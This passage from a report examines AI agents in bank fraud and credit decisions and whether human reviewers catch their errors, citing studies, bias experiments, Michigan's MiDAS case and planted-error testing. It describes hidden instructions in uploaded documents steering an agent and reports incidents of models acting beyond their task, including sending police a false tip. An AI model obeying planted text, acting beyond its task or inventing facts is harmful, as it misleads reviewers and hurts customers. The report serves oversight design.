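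None of these rules sets a minimum catch rate, the share of an agent's wrong recommendations that reviewers correct. They also set no minimum time per case or maximum number of cases per reviewer. A loan officer with 12 files in an eight-hour day has 40 minutes for each, and one with 120 files has four. Both can have the same training and the same formal power to override the agent. A supervisor might well conclude that the second officer lacks the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires, but the article gives no numerical standard for judging the lender.

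The rules also don't specify what the reviewer has to look at. The ICO comes closest by demanding that the reviewer consider all available input data. With an agent, someone still has to decide whether the reviewer should read the agent's summary, the documents behind it, or the records the agent never requested.

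## How well agents investigate and assess credit, and how they fail

How an agent tends to go wrong determines what a reviewer should look at. A careful reviewer can correct an agent that misjudges evidence in the file, but may find nothing wrong if the agent never collected the evidence or made some up. Banks mostly publish how much time their agents save, so the evidence on errors comes from researchers' tests.

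### A fraud agent that did worse than a simple threshold

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) tests whether an agent that investigates uncertain payments makes better decisions than the classifier that scored them. The payments came from PaySim, a simulated set of 6.4 million mobile money transactions, of which 0.13% are fraudulent. Sharma first removed a flaw in the simulation. The sender's balance changed by almost exactly the amount sent in nearly all frauds, but in only about a fifth of legitimate payments. Removing this clue lowered the classifier's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks frauds above legitimate payments, from 0.998 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect.

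The agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a model that Meta released in December 2024. It received only a case number and had four tools for collecting evidence:

- the details of the transaction;
- the classifier's score, with the five largest feature attributions, which divide the score among the inputs that produced it;
- the sender's and recipient's links to other accounts;
- the payment's distance from the most similar known frauds and the most similar known legitimate payments.

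The agent then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" (pass the case to a person) and write a rationale. Its instructions were to treat the classifier's score as the strongest single signal.

Sharma gave the agent 60 payments with scores between 0.2 and 0.8, half of them fraudulent. The agent got 39 right (65%), while a rule that labels a payment as fraud whenever its score is at least 0.5 got 43 right (72%). They disagreed on eight payments, all of which the rule labeled as fraud and the agent did not. The agent was wrong on six of the eight, so it would have released six frauds that the rule caught. It wrote a coherent rationale each time, and it did not choose to escalate any of the 60 cases.

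One of the six was a cash-out of 411,567 in PaySim's currency. The receiving account had started with a balance of zero and had received money from nine senders, and the classifier's score was 0.677. In its rationale, the agent called the score "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that the nine senders "could suggest a suspicious pattern". It still cleared the payment because the nearest legitimate example was closer (a distance of 0.014) than the nearest fraud (0.072). The agent gave the same kind of reason in all eight disagreements.

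This comparison may favor legitimate payments because they outnumber frauds by more than 700 to 1 in PaySim, and the nearest example in a large pool tends to be closer than the nearest in a small one. Dunning's agent could make a similar mistake. Its two closest past cases are a confirmed fraud and a new landscaping business, and if the landscaper looks slightly more similar, the agent might release her $6,400 despite everything else it found.

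After seeing these results, Sharma devised a rule that escalates a case to a person if the agent disagrees with the classifier and the score is either at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule escalated two of the 60 cases, both of them agent errors. The agent was right in 39 of the remaining 58 (67%). Sharma designed and tested the rule on the same cases, so this doesn't show that it would work on new ones. If a reviewer corrected both escalated cases, the number of correct decisions would rise from 39 to 41, still below the 43 that the threshold gets right without an agent. Sending all eight disagreements to a reviewer who never errs would raise it to 45. The classifier also got the agent's other 15 errors wrong, so no rule based on disagreement could catch them.

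The experiment is weak evidence that agents make fraud decisions worse. If the agent and the threshold were equally good, eight disagreements would split six to two or more unevenly about 29% of the time. Sharma ran one fairly old model once, on simulated data. The agent's tools also drew on the same data as the classifier, so they could add little new information. A bank's agent can look up facts that the classifier never had, such as the new phone on Dunning's account. The stronger finding is that the agent gave coherent rationales for its wrong decisions as well as its right ones. No fraud analyst read the case files, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would have noticed the errors.

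### Tracing stolen money with a newer model

Results are better for a newer model with more data to search. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 24 real cryptocurrency incidents from 2018 to 2025. In each one, the agent started from a few known transfers and searched Ethereum transaction records for the rest of the network through which the money had moved. Fu and colleagues then compared its findings with the transfers that earlier studies had linked to the laundering.

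The agent's median precision, the share of its submitted transfers that belonged to the case, was 95%. Its median recall, the share of the case's transfers that it submitted, was 66%. In 23 of the 24 cases, the agent also found relevant addresses that were not among its starting clues. Its file would be useful to an investigator who would otherwise have to trace these transfers by hand.

But some results were very poor, which the median does not show. The table describes four cases, including how many of the relevant transfers appeared in the agent's search results.

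| Case | Relevant transfers | Share that the searches returned | Transfers the agent submitted | Correct ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 100% | 712 | 712 |
| ATO | 51 | 100% | 333 | 51 |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 100% | 6 | 1 |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 2% | 2,085 | 1,964 |

Bybit is the most worrying case for a reviewer. Someone who checked all 2,085 transfers the agent reported would find 94% of them correct and might reasonably conclude that the agent had done well, but more than 197,000 transfers were missing. Recall was below 2% in the three largest cases. In BadgerDAO, the agent saw every relevant transfer but included only one.

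Some omissions were sensible. In the Vulcan Forged case, the agent left out some payments because the stolen money had mixed with other funds and the agent could not confirm the payments' link to the theft. A careful human investigator might have done the same.

In these 24 cases, everyone already knew that something had gone wrong. Dunning's agent has to decide whether there is any fraud at all, and skill at tracing money doesn't show that an agent can do this. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tests a closer task, sorting money laundering alerts into suspicious and harmless ones. It reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. A language model given little beyond the alert scored 0.41, worse than conventional classifiers. With retrieved evidence it scored 0.59, and the full system reached 0.62 but still made many mistakes.

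### Reading a borrower's documents

The lending test closest to Ortega's application is *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which covers reading bank statements. Its 47 questions are based on what users had asked a working mortgage assistant, such as which deposits count as large. The models answered each question for four sets of synthetic documents. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an F1 score of 80.8%, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were within a point of it. Models released since June 2026 may do better.

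Gemini answered 97% of the yes-or-no questions correctly but scored 72% when it had to list transactions. It included a wrong transaction in roughly a third of its lists but never left out a correct one. If the agent assessing Ortega made the same kind of mistake, it might list his $4,800 insurance payout as earnings. A loan officer reading the list has a fair chance of noticing an extra item, but would have to go back to the statements to notice a missing one.

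Toles and colleagues reduced these errors by having each model rate its confidence in every transaction from 1 to 5 and keeping only those rated 5. This raised Gemini's overall score to 83.6% and improved six of the seven models tested, though it also led to a few more omissions.

The errors were also consistent. When Gemini answered a question wrongly for one set of documents, it answered the same question wrongly for a second set 76% of the time, compared with 7% when its first answer was right. This is partly because some questions are harder than others, but Toles and colleagues attribute most of the errors to false beliefs, such as that every wire transfer is international. A lender that finds such a belief can correct the agent's instructions and recheck old files. Running the agent again and comparing the answers would often miss the mistake, because the agent would repeat it.

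### Systems built to support a reviewer

*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a prototype credit-decision system designed around a human reviewer, in which the language model plays no part in estimating risk. A classifier calculates the probability of default from 18 facts about the loan and the borrower. Other components compute feature attributions, find relevant sections of the lending policy and query a database of past loans. A routing component sends each question to the right part of the system, and the system then assembles the results for the reviewer, who makes the decision.

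Tiwari tested the classifier on 56,311 loans that the US platform Lending Club made in 2018. It wrongly flagged 34% of the borrowers who repaid as likely to default, and missed 35% of those who defaulted. About three in four of the borrowers it flagged had repaid. Its probabilities were only slightly more accurate than giving every borrower the average default rate. The data cover only approved loans, so they contain no outcomes for applicants Lending Club refused.

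The other parts of CredWise did well on small tests. The best search method put the right policy section first for 26 of 28 questions, all six database queries worked, and the router chose correctly in 43 of 45 cases. Tiwari tested the complete package on a single applicant, and only to check that it contained all the expected items. The package is well organized, but it is built around a score that is often wrong, and none of these tests measured whether it helps a loan officer decide.

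*Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that drafts suspicious activity reports. A planning agent assigns specialized agents to look for warning signs, such as unusual locations or bursts of payments. Another agent writes the draft, a further agent checks it against the specialized agents' findings, and a human investigator edits the result.

Six investigators from a fintech company rated the drafts from 1 to 5. The average was 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. Naik and colleagues convert the efficiency rating to 61% and report that the system saves investigators about 61% of their time. This is a mistake, because they report only opinions, not measured times, and 3.06 is close to the middle of the scale. The same conversion would turn the lowest possible rating into a 20% saving.

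Axelsen and colleagues evaluated the compliance prototype that produced the wash-trading file through walkthroughs and by asking compliance staff whether its reports were complete and useful. They did not measure how often the agent was right about a case. They noticed that a single risk threshold for all cases produced few escalations, and they expect to have to adjust it. They estimate that the system could cut the work on each report by more than 98%, from an industry average of about two hours. This would leave less than two and a half minutes per case, including human review.

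None of these studies gave reviewers a wrong recommendation to see whether they would correct it. Two of them involved people, but only to judge the system's output.

### Racial disparity in mortgage decisions

An agent can also treat applicants differently because of their race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave language models real loan applications and varied only the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The gap was widest for people with low credit scores and for riskier loans. Instructing the models to make unbiased decisions largely removed the gap.

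*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, found the same pattern across several generations of models. It also tested cases in which only a name or location hinted at the applicant's race. Simple changes to the instructions still reduced the disparity. When the models had no information about race, their recommendations agreed closely with real lenders' decisions.

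More recent work casts doubt on this easy remedy. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused, all from neighborhoods with large minority populations. Each model received every application twice, once with a description of the applicant's actual neighborhood and once with a description of a mostly white neighborhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. The applicant's finances were identical in both versions.

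Three of the four models refused applications from minority neighborhoods significantly more often than the same applications with a mostly white neighborhood. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of applications in their original form and 34.0% when the neighborhood was mostly white. The fourth model, from Mistral, showed almost no gap in its decisions, but it gave applicants from minority neighborhoods more reasons for refusal. In the same New York comparison, it cited the uninformative reason "other" in 51% of refusals for the original neighborhood and 8% for the white one.

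Instructions had mixed effects. Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighborhood's demographics cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but telling it to act as a fair lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. The Qwen model's gap grew from 4.1 to 6.8 points under a general instruction to be fair and obey the law.

These results probably overstate the problem for a lender with a good system. The models were much smaller than those a bank would be likely to use, and they had no credit scores, so the neighborhood may have influenced them more. The prompt also stated the share of minority residents. A lender could leave that figure out, but Bowen and colleagues' work with names and locations suggests that this would not be enough. An instruction that worked for one model may not work for another, so a lender has to test instructions on its own model.

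Toles and colleagues found a related problem in how models read bank statements. They asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin, and varied only the sender's name. On average, the models picked out 16% of deposits from people with English names and 74% of those from people with non-English names, rising to 92% for names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. A name is very weak evidence of where money came from, even though the word "could" invites a broad answer. If a lender then asks for documents on every deposit marked as foreign, an electrician whose customers have non-English names must provide more paperwork to get the same loan.

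### What a reviewer could see of each failure

The table sorts the failures by what would reveal them, using the two invented cases.

| Failure | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighted evidence | The agent treats Ortega's insurance payout as income | The evidence in the file |
| Invented facts | A draft report describes a phone call with Dunning that never took place | The original record behind each statement |
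| Missing evidence | The 24-month search leaves out Dunning's payment to a roofer | A list of the agent's searches and their limits |
| Hidden instructions | Text in an uploaded document steers the assessment | The original documents, if they don't support the recommendation |
| Actions beyond the task | The agent files a report that it should only have drafted | A log of every action, which the agent cannot edit |
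| Biased treatment | The agent refuses Ortega but would accept him in another neighborhood | Tests on many pairs of applications |

Misweighted evidence is the easiest failure to find because everything the reviewer needs is in the file. In Sharma's example, the file showed both the nine senders and the high score. But the reviewer has to weigh the evidence independently, because a rationale presents it in the order and with the emphasis that led to the agent's answer. A rationale may also leave out what influenced the agent.

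Missing evidence is harder to find, and a search log only partly helps. In Dunning's case, the log would show that the agent stopped at 24 months, which might prompt a reviewer to look further back. In the BadgerDAO case, the log would show a thorough search, so the reviewer would have to compare the search results with the final file to see what the agent had dropped.

When Naik and colleagues gave raw case data to older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, without the rest of their system, the models invented transactions and contacts with customers on complex cases, even when told not to. Checking and correcting the drafts took as much time as the models had saved. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* counts three kinds of invention: figures that contradict the evidence, references to policies that don't exist, and claims with no source. Software could check many of the figures and policy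 references, which would leave the reviewer more time for the unsourced claims. A person can easily spot some inventions by comparing the model's stated reason with its inputs. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, a model adapted for finance cited applicants' credit history against them although it had received no credit information.

Hidden instructions are a risk wherever an agent reads material that an outsider wrote. An applicant can upload a document containing text that the model follows as an instruction, and a person looking at the page may not notice it. In *FraudBench*, Pai and Xian (2026) tried this and nine other kinds of fraud on bank customer service agents. Across 107 attacks of all kinds, four agents responded safely in only 49% to 65% of cases. The test was preliminary and the agents were talking to customers, so these rates don't apply to an agent that investigates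 alerts. A reviewer may not need to find the hidden text to prevent the harm. If the figures in Ortega's tax return don't support the recommendation, the loan officer has enough reason to stop the case.

When an agent goes beyond its task, the reviewer may never get a recommendation to reject, because the agent has already acted. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that during tests and internal work, its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. Fortune reported that month that in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam, but about two months passed before anyone detected it and told the police. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended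 live internet access for its internal evaluations.

Telling the agent not to file reports is a weak safeguard. The models that Naik and colleagues prompted directly invented details against their instructions, and Sharma's agent overruled the classifier's score although it had been told that score was the strongest signal. In CredWise, Tiwari instead restricts the database component to reading approved tables, and it blocks any query that would change the data. The bank should likewise give the investigating agent no access to the filing system.

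## Whether human reviewers catch an agent's errors

A reviewer can fail a customer by approving a wrong recommendation or by overriding a correct one. The largest experiment with bank employees mainly found them overriding correct recommendations, although most discussion of human oversight is about reviewers approving wrong ones.

### Professionals who ignored good advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran this experiment in 2023 with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The bankers chose whom to lend to, and the human resources staff chose whom to hire for an arithmetic task. The bankers' applicants were 528 members of the public who had already played a game in which each received a loan of 100 units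 of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay. On average they repaid 108.

The researchers trained two versions of a classifier to predict how applicants would perform. One used gender and nationality among its inputs and favored men and Germans, while the other excluded both. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from one version or no advice. The screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The researchers also warned people using the discriminatory version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

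The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair version than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither very often. According to a conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, they chose an applicant whom the classifier clearly preferred only about 55% of the time. Tossing a coin would have given 50%. The bankers would have earned more by following either version:

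| Advice | Average repayment from the applicants they chose | Average repayment from the applicants the classifier recommended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 109.1 | – |
| Fair classifier | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Discriminatory classifier | 109.8 | 119.8 |

Without advice, the bankers did no better than chance at picking applicants, and advice did not improve their results. The table probably exaggerates the classifiers' lead, because the researchers trained the classifiers on the same applicants the professionals then chose from.

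The professionals ignored most of the good advice, but even this weak influence changed who was successful. Across both professions, those who received no advice tended to favor women and Germans. Those who used the fair classifier showed no preference for women, while those who used the discriminatory one, whose advice also worked against Italians, preferred men.

Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the results to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would lead to better decisions. Interviews with 13 participants suggest some possible reasons. Participants thought they were better than the AI at judging individual cases, but complained that they never learned whether a decision had been right and had no guidance on when to override the AI. When their employer's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the employer first.

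The experiment is a poor guide to how Ortega's loan officer would behave, because the professionals saw six facts about each applicant, could not ask questions and had only a few euros at stake. But it suggests that professional experience alone does not make someone good at correcting a model, at least when the person has only the information the model was given.

### Lenders who knew more than the model

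An earlier experiment had the opposite result. *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) studied companies that supply goods to other businesses on credit. These lenders used a platform called Credit2B, which gave every customer a credit score and a recommended credit limit. The researchers randomly gave half of the lenders a slider that started at the recommended limit, with instructions inviting them to adjust it using their expertise and private information.

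The working paper, *Machine + Man* (2019), covers 428 lenders with close to 500,000 customers. Lenders with the slider departed further from the recommended limits, and over the next two months, late payment in their portfolios fell by 13% more than in the other group. They moved credit from some customers to others without lending more overall.

The improvement came from privately held customers with no social media accounts. Lenders sometimes know things about such companies that no database contains. One lender, for example, noted a customer's assurance that "we will eventually pay you guys". For publicly traded customers and those on social media, lenders with the slider did no better than lenders without it. When several lenders competed for the same customer, the slider led to worse payment performance, apparently because lenders accepted more risk to win sales.

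Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions, and the researchers did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare. Still, the random assignment makes this good evidence that human judgment can improve on a model's recommendation. The result most likely differs from the Joint Research Centre's because these lenders had information the model lacked.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports similar findings from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers decide on applications after seeing an AI model's recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's advice when decisions used more soft information (knowledge that is hard to express as a number, such as a borrower's reputation), and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

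Loan officers may also need encouragement to disagree with AI recommendations. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate those recommendations critically.

People do not always judge difficult cases better than algorithms do. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concludes from a case study that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous credit decisions. But *Rise of the Machines*, a randomized experiment in car lending, found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the human underwriters did much worse on risky and complex ones. The experiment did not test people reviewing an algorithm's decisions,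 but it gives lenders reason to doubt that a loan officer will improve a decision just because the case is hard.

All of these studies used models that return a score or a recommendation. Reviewers may have less of an advantage over agents, which can read a lender's notes and search for a customer's social media accounts. Dunning's reviewer can still call her and learn about the builder, but a reviewer who only rereads the agent's file is in much the same position as the bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

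### Why reviewers approve wrong recommendations

Automation bias is partly a sensible response to an accurate agent. If an agent is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything unread is also right 98% of the time. Spending half an hour carefully checking each case can raise that by at most two percentage points. Skipping the check saves the reviewer effort on every case, and most of the harm from the few mistakes falls on the customer.

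Reviewers also tend to become less vigilant when errors are rare. A reviewer who checks 100 recommendations a day will see an average of two wrong ones a day if the agent's error rate is 2%, but only one every five days if it is 0.2%. After days of correct recommendations, it is hard to read the next one as if it might be wrong. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders are beginning to worry about this complacency.

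A better agent can make its reviewers less useful. Suppose an agent makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases and reviewers catch 70% of them, so 60 get through. After an upgrade, the agent makes only 20 errors, but the reviewers have grown used to approving its work and catch only 20% of them, so 16 get through. Customers are better off, but the reviewers now correct four errors instead of 140. The bank relies almost entirely on the agent, even though under its procedures human review is still the safeguard.

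Time pressure makes it harder for reviewers to reject the agent's answer. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, points out that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Approving usually takes one click, but a reviewer who disagrees may have to investigate further and write a justification. If the bank measures cases closed per hour, that extra work lowers the reviewer's score.

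A finished case file also anchors the reviewer, who starts from the agent's conclusion and adjusts it too little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which participants decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithmic risk score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions because they anchored on it. Ortega's loan officer could likewise confirm the arithmetic in his file without ever asking whether the agent used the right income figure.

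Employers often blame people more for overriding an agent than for agreeing with it. Suppose the agent recommends freezing Dunning's account. A reviewer who agrees and is wrong has followed the procedure, and shares responsibility with the agent's developers and the managers who bought it. If the reviewer releases the payment and it proves to be fraud, the reviewer alone has overruled a warning and lost $6,400. A reviewer worried about keeping the job will therefore demand stronger evidence for disagreeing than for agreeing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career. A bank would then have to judge an override by what the reviewer could have known at the time, since some reasonable overrides will turn out badly.

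People can also feel less responsible for a decision when they follow an algorithm. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research in which people who followed a biased algorithm did not necessarily feel guilty, possibly because they saw it as an authority responsible for the decision.

Over time, reviewers may lose the skills they need to disagree with an agent. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants, where automation takes over the routine work that maintains operators' skills but leaves them to deal with the rare failures. The same could happen in lending. According to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a presentation of the Chinese study, people made all the company's loan decisions from 2016 to 2020. AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and loan officers have since decided with its advice. Officers who assessed loans before 2021 could draw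 on that experience when the company brought people back, but someone who joined in 2024 may never have judged an application without an AI recommendation. It is unclear how quickly such skills fade, but a bank can preserve them by regularly giving reviewers cases to investigate from the beginning.

### Why reviewers reject good recommendations

The same reviewer can trust an agent too much in some cases and too little in others. People may reject good advice because they want to stay in control, do not understand the reasoning, or have different goals from the system's designers. They may also accept advice selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a study of police officers who followed an AI system's recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Reviewers like this look independent because they regularly override the agent, but they do so when it contradicts their existing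 opinions, whether or not it is wrong.

In lending, this can reintroduce discrimination that the lender has tried to remove. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals' stated preferences for certain kinds of applicants influenced their choices as much when they had advice from the fair classifier as when they had no advice. If Ortega's agent correctly recommends approval and a loan officer refuses him out of a vague distrust of self-employed people, human review has caused the harm it was supposed to prevent. Besides testing the agent for bias, lenders should examine who benefits and who loses from overrides.

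### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan provides a rare comparison between fraud findings made by a computer alone and findings that also involved staff. In October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a system that compared records, identified suspected fraud and assessed penalties, which state law set at 400%. MiDAS followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent. For example, it treated a claimant's failure to return a questionnaire as fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a later court case. The agency let MiDAS decide cases alone until August 2015.

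The state then reviewed the findings that people had not appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results:

| | Computer only | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

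The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier, smaller review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December. That review included about 22,000 computer-only cases, according to the Associated Press (2017).

The difference between the 85% and 44% error rates may not be due to the investigators, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random, and their cases may have been different from the start. The figures also include only people who received a penalty and leave out anyone an investigator cleared, which makes it impossible to calculate the share of errors that investigators caught.

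Michigan's investigators could have been very good or very poor at finding mistakes, depending on how many of the cases sent to them were wrong. Suppose they confirmed every real fraud. If 85 of every 100 cases were wrong, they must have confirmed about 12 errors along with the 15 real frauds for 44% of confirmed findings to be wrong. They would have caught the other 73 errors, a catch rate of 86%. If only 50 of every 100 cases were wrong, they would have missed about 39 errors, a catch rate of 21%.

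Whatever share of errors the reviewers caught, roughly 9,900 cases, some involving the same person, ended in findings that the state later withdrew. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report on cases with staff involvement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Averaging would show wages of $500 in every week, so the person would seem to have worked while claiming. An investigator who accepted the averages could examine the case carefully and still wrongly find fraud.

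A reviewer who relies on the system's facts repeats its mistakes, as with the 24-month search in Dunning's case. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency obtained new information by contacting the claimant, which a reviewer could have done the first time. The original staff involvement had supposedly included such contact too, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017).

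In most reversed cases, the agency concluded that people had received benefits they were not owed but had not intended to commit fraud. It also reversed cases that relied on averaged wages when the employer supplied no weekly figures, and some of those claimants may have been guilty. But a fraud penalty requires intent, and wage records alone are weak evidence of intent.

Some employees noticed problems. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice was not followed. The agency's director eventually ended fully automated decisions after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. Claimants also sued the head of the unit that collected repayments, who had no power to stop collection,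 and the court dismissed the claim against her.

Michigan later agreed to a $20 million settlement, and a new state law banned fraud findings without human verification. The 44% reversal rate suggests that this law alone would not have prevented many of the mistakes. An investigator would also have needed to question how the agency calculated weekly wages and to have the authority to change the calculation.

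### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to wrong advice, and when they do override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. If this is true, requiring human oversight does not make a flawed algorithm safe, but it can make the algorithm look safe enough to adopt. The agency and its supplier then get to use the system, while frontline employees take the blame for errors they had little chance of preventing.

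Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before using it. The public would then have a say in whether to approve the algorithm's use.

Other researchers accept much of this diagnosis but think institutions can design effective oversight. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an effective overseer needs causal power to change the outcome, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the system and the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Michigan's head of collections lacked causal power, and investigators who saw only averaged wages lacked epistemic access. Boredom or exhaustion can weaken self-control, and a reviewer whose main aim is to empty the queue lacks fitting intentions.

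Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into layers. One person might correct individual outputs as they appear, while others look for patterns across many cases and change the system, and compliance staff enforce legal duties. In Michigan, an investigator could have cleared one claimant, but someone looking at thousands of cases was better placed to discover that averaging wages was producing false findings. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight as a whole by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They also agree with Green that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

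The disagreement is mostly over whether institutions will meet these conditions in practice. Costello and colleagues' experiment counts against the strongest version of Green's claim, since lenders with useful private information improved on a model. But it doesn't show that a fraud reviewer with two minutes per alert can do the same. Green's demand for evidence is reasonable either way. He wrote about governments, and a bank doesn't need public approval to buy an agent, but its banking supervisor could ask for the same evidence.

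Removing the reviewer would not solve the problem Green describes, because an unreliable agent would still be unreliable. A bank that takes his argument seriously should first decide whether the agent is good enough to use without a reviewer, then measure what a reviewer adds.

### Why the override rate proves nothing

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations and 2% of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 30% of the 20 errors, they correct six and miss 14.

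Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they catch 30% of the agent's 20 mistakes but wrongly override 3% of its 980 correct recommendations, they leave 14 mistakes and add about 29, for a total of 43. At that catch rate, review reduces the number of mistakes only if reviewers wrongly override fewer than six correct recommendations, or about 0.6%. Banks should also weigh mistakes by the harm they do, since stopping one fraud that would have emptied a customer's savings may be worth several short delays to legitimate payments.

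The override rate, the easiest of these figures to collect, doesn't show which of these things is happening. The three invented banks below all have an override rate of 1%, or 10 overrides in 1,000 recommendations.

| | Agent's errors | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations overridden | Wrong outcomes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank B | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
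| Bank C | 20 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

Bank A's reviewers are perfect. Bank B's miss four errors in five, and Bank C would have better results without any reviewers.

Time per case has similar limits. A very short time can identify an inadequate review, but a longer time doesn't show that a review was good. If a reviewer approves a 15-page loan file in 20 seconds, the bank can be fairly sure that nobody read it. But a reviewer who keeps the file open for 20 minutes may have spent that time on the phone about another case.

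### Testing reviewers with planted errors

To measure the catch rate, a bank needs cases in which it knows the recommendation is wrong. It can create them by taking closed cases with established outcomes, changing the agent's file or recommendation, and placing them in the normal queue. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags. The bank must make sure a planted case can't freeze an account or send a refusal, whatever the reviewer decides.

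The number of planted errors determines how precise the result is. For a 95% confidence interval, the usual approximation is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

The number of planted errors the bank needs is 3.84 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*², where *p* is the expected catch rate and *d* is the margin of error. To estimate a catch rate near 70% to within 10 percentage points, the bank needs 3.84 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.01, or about 81 planted errors. A margin of five points would require about 323.

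Finding 81 natural errors would take much more work. At an error rate of 2%, the bank would have to reinvestigate about 4,050 recommendations to find them. At half an hour each, this would take about 2,025 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

Planting many errors at once can make reviewers look better than they are. If a bank adds 81 planted errors to a queue of 1,000 cases, the share of wrong recommendations rises from 2% to more than 9%, and reviewers who keep finding mistakes are likely to pay more attention. Adding one planted error for every 100 real cases would raise it only to about 3%. At that rate, Dunning's bank, with 1,079 alerts a day, could plant 81 errors in about eight days.

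The test should also include different kinds of errors, with a separate catch rate for each. Reviewers might catch 90% of the phone calls an agent invented but only 10% of the searches it stopped too early. If the bank plants equal numbers of both, the overall catch rate will be 50%, which is far from the rate for either kind. The test is also limited to the kinds of errors the testers have thought of.

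Results for individual reviewers are much less precise. If five people share 81 planted errors, each sees about 16, and the margin of error for one person's catch rate is more than 20 percentage points. Firing or rewarding people based on these results would be unfair, and would encourage them to look for test cases instead of reviewing real ones. The bank can still use the planted errors for training by showing reviewers what they missed soon afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including known wrong cases in reviewers' training. Doing so would also give reviewers some of the feedback that the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study said they lacked.

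### Blind second review

Planted errors reveal little about mistakes nobody anticipated. To find these, the bank can give a sample of real cases to a second reviewer who sees neither the agent's recommendation nor the first reviewer's decision. The second reviewer must start from the original alert or application and choose which records to search, or both reviewers will miss whatever the agent's searches left out.

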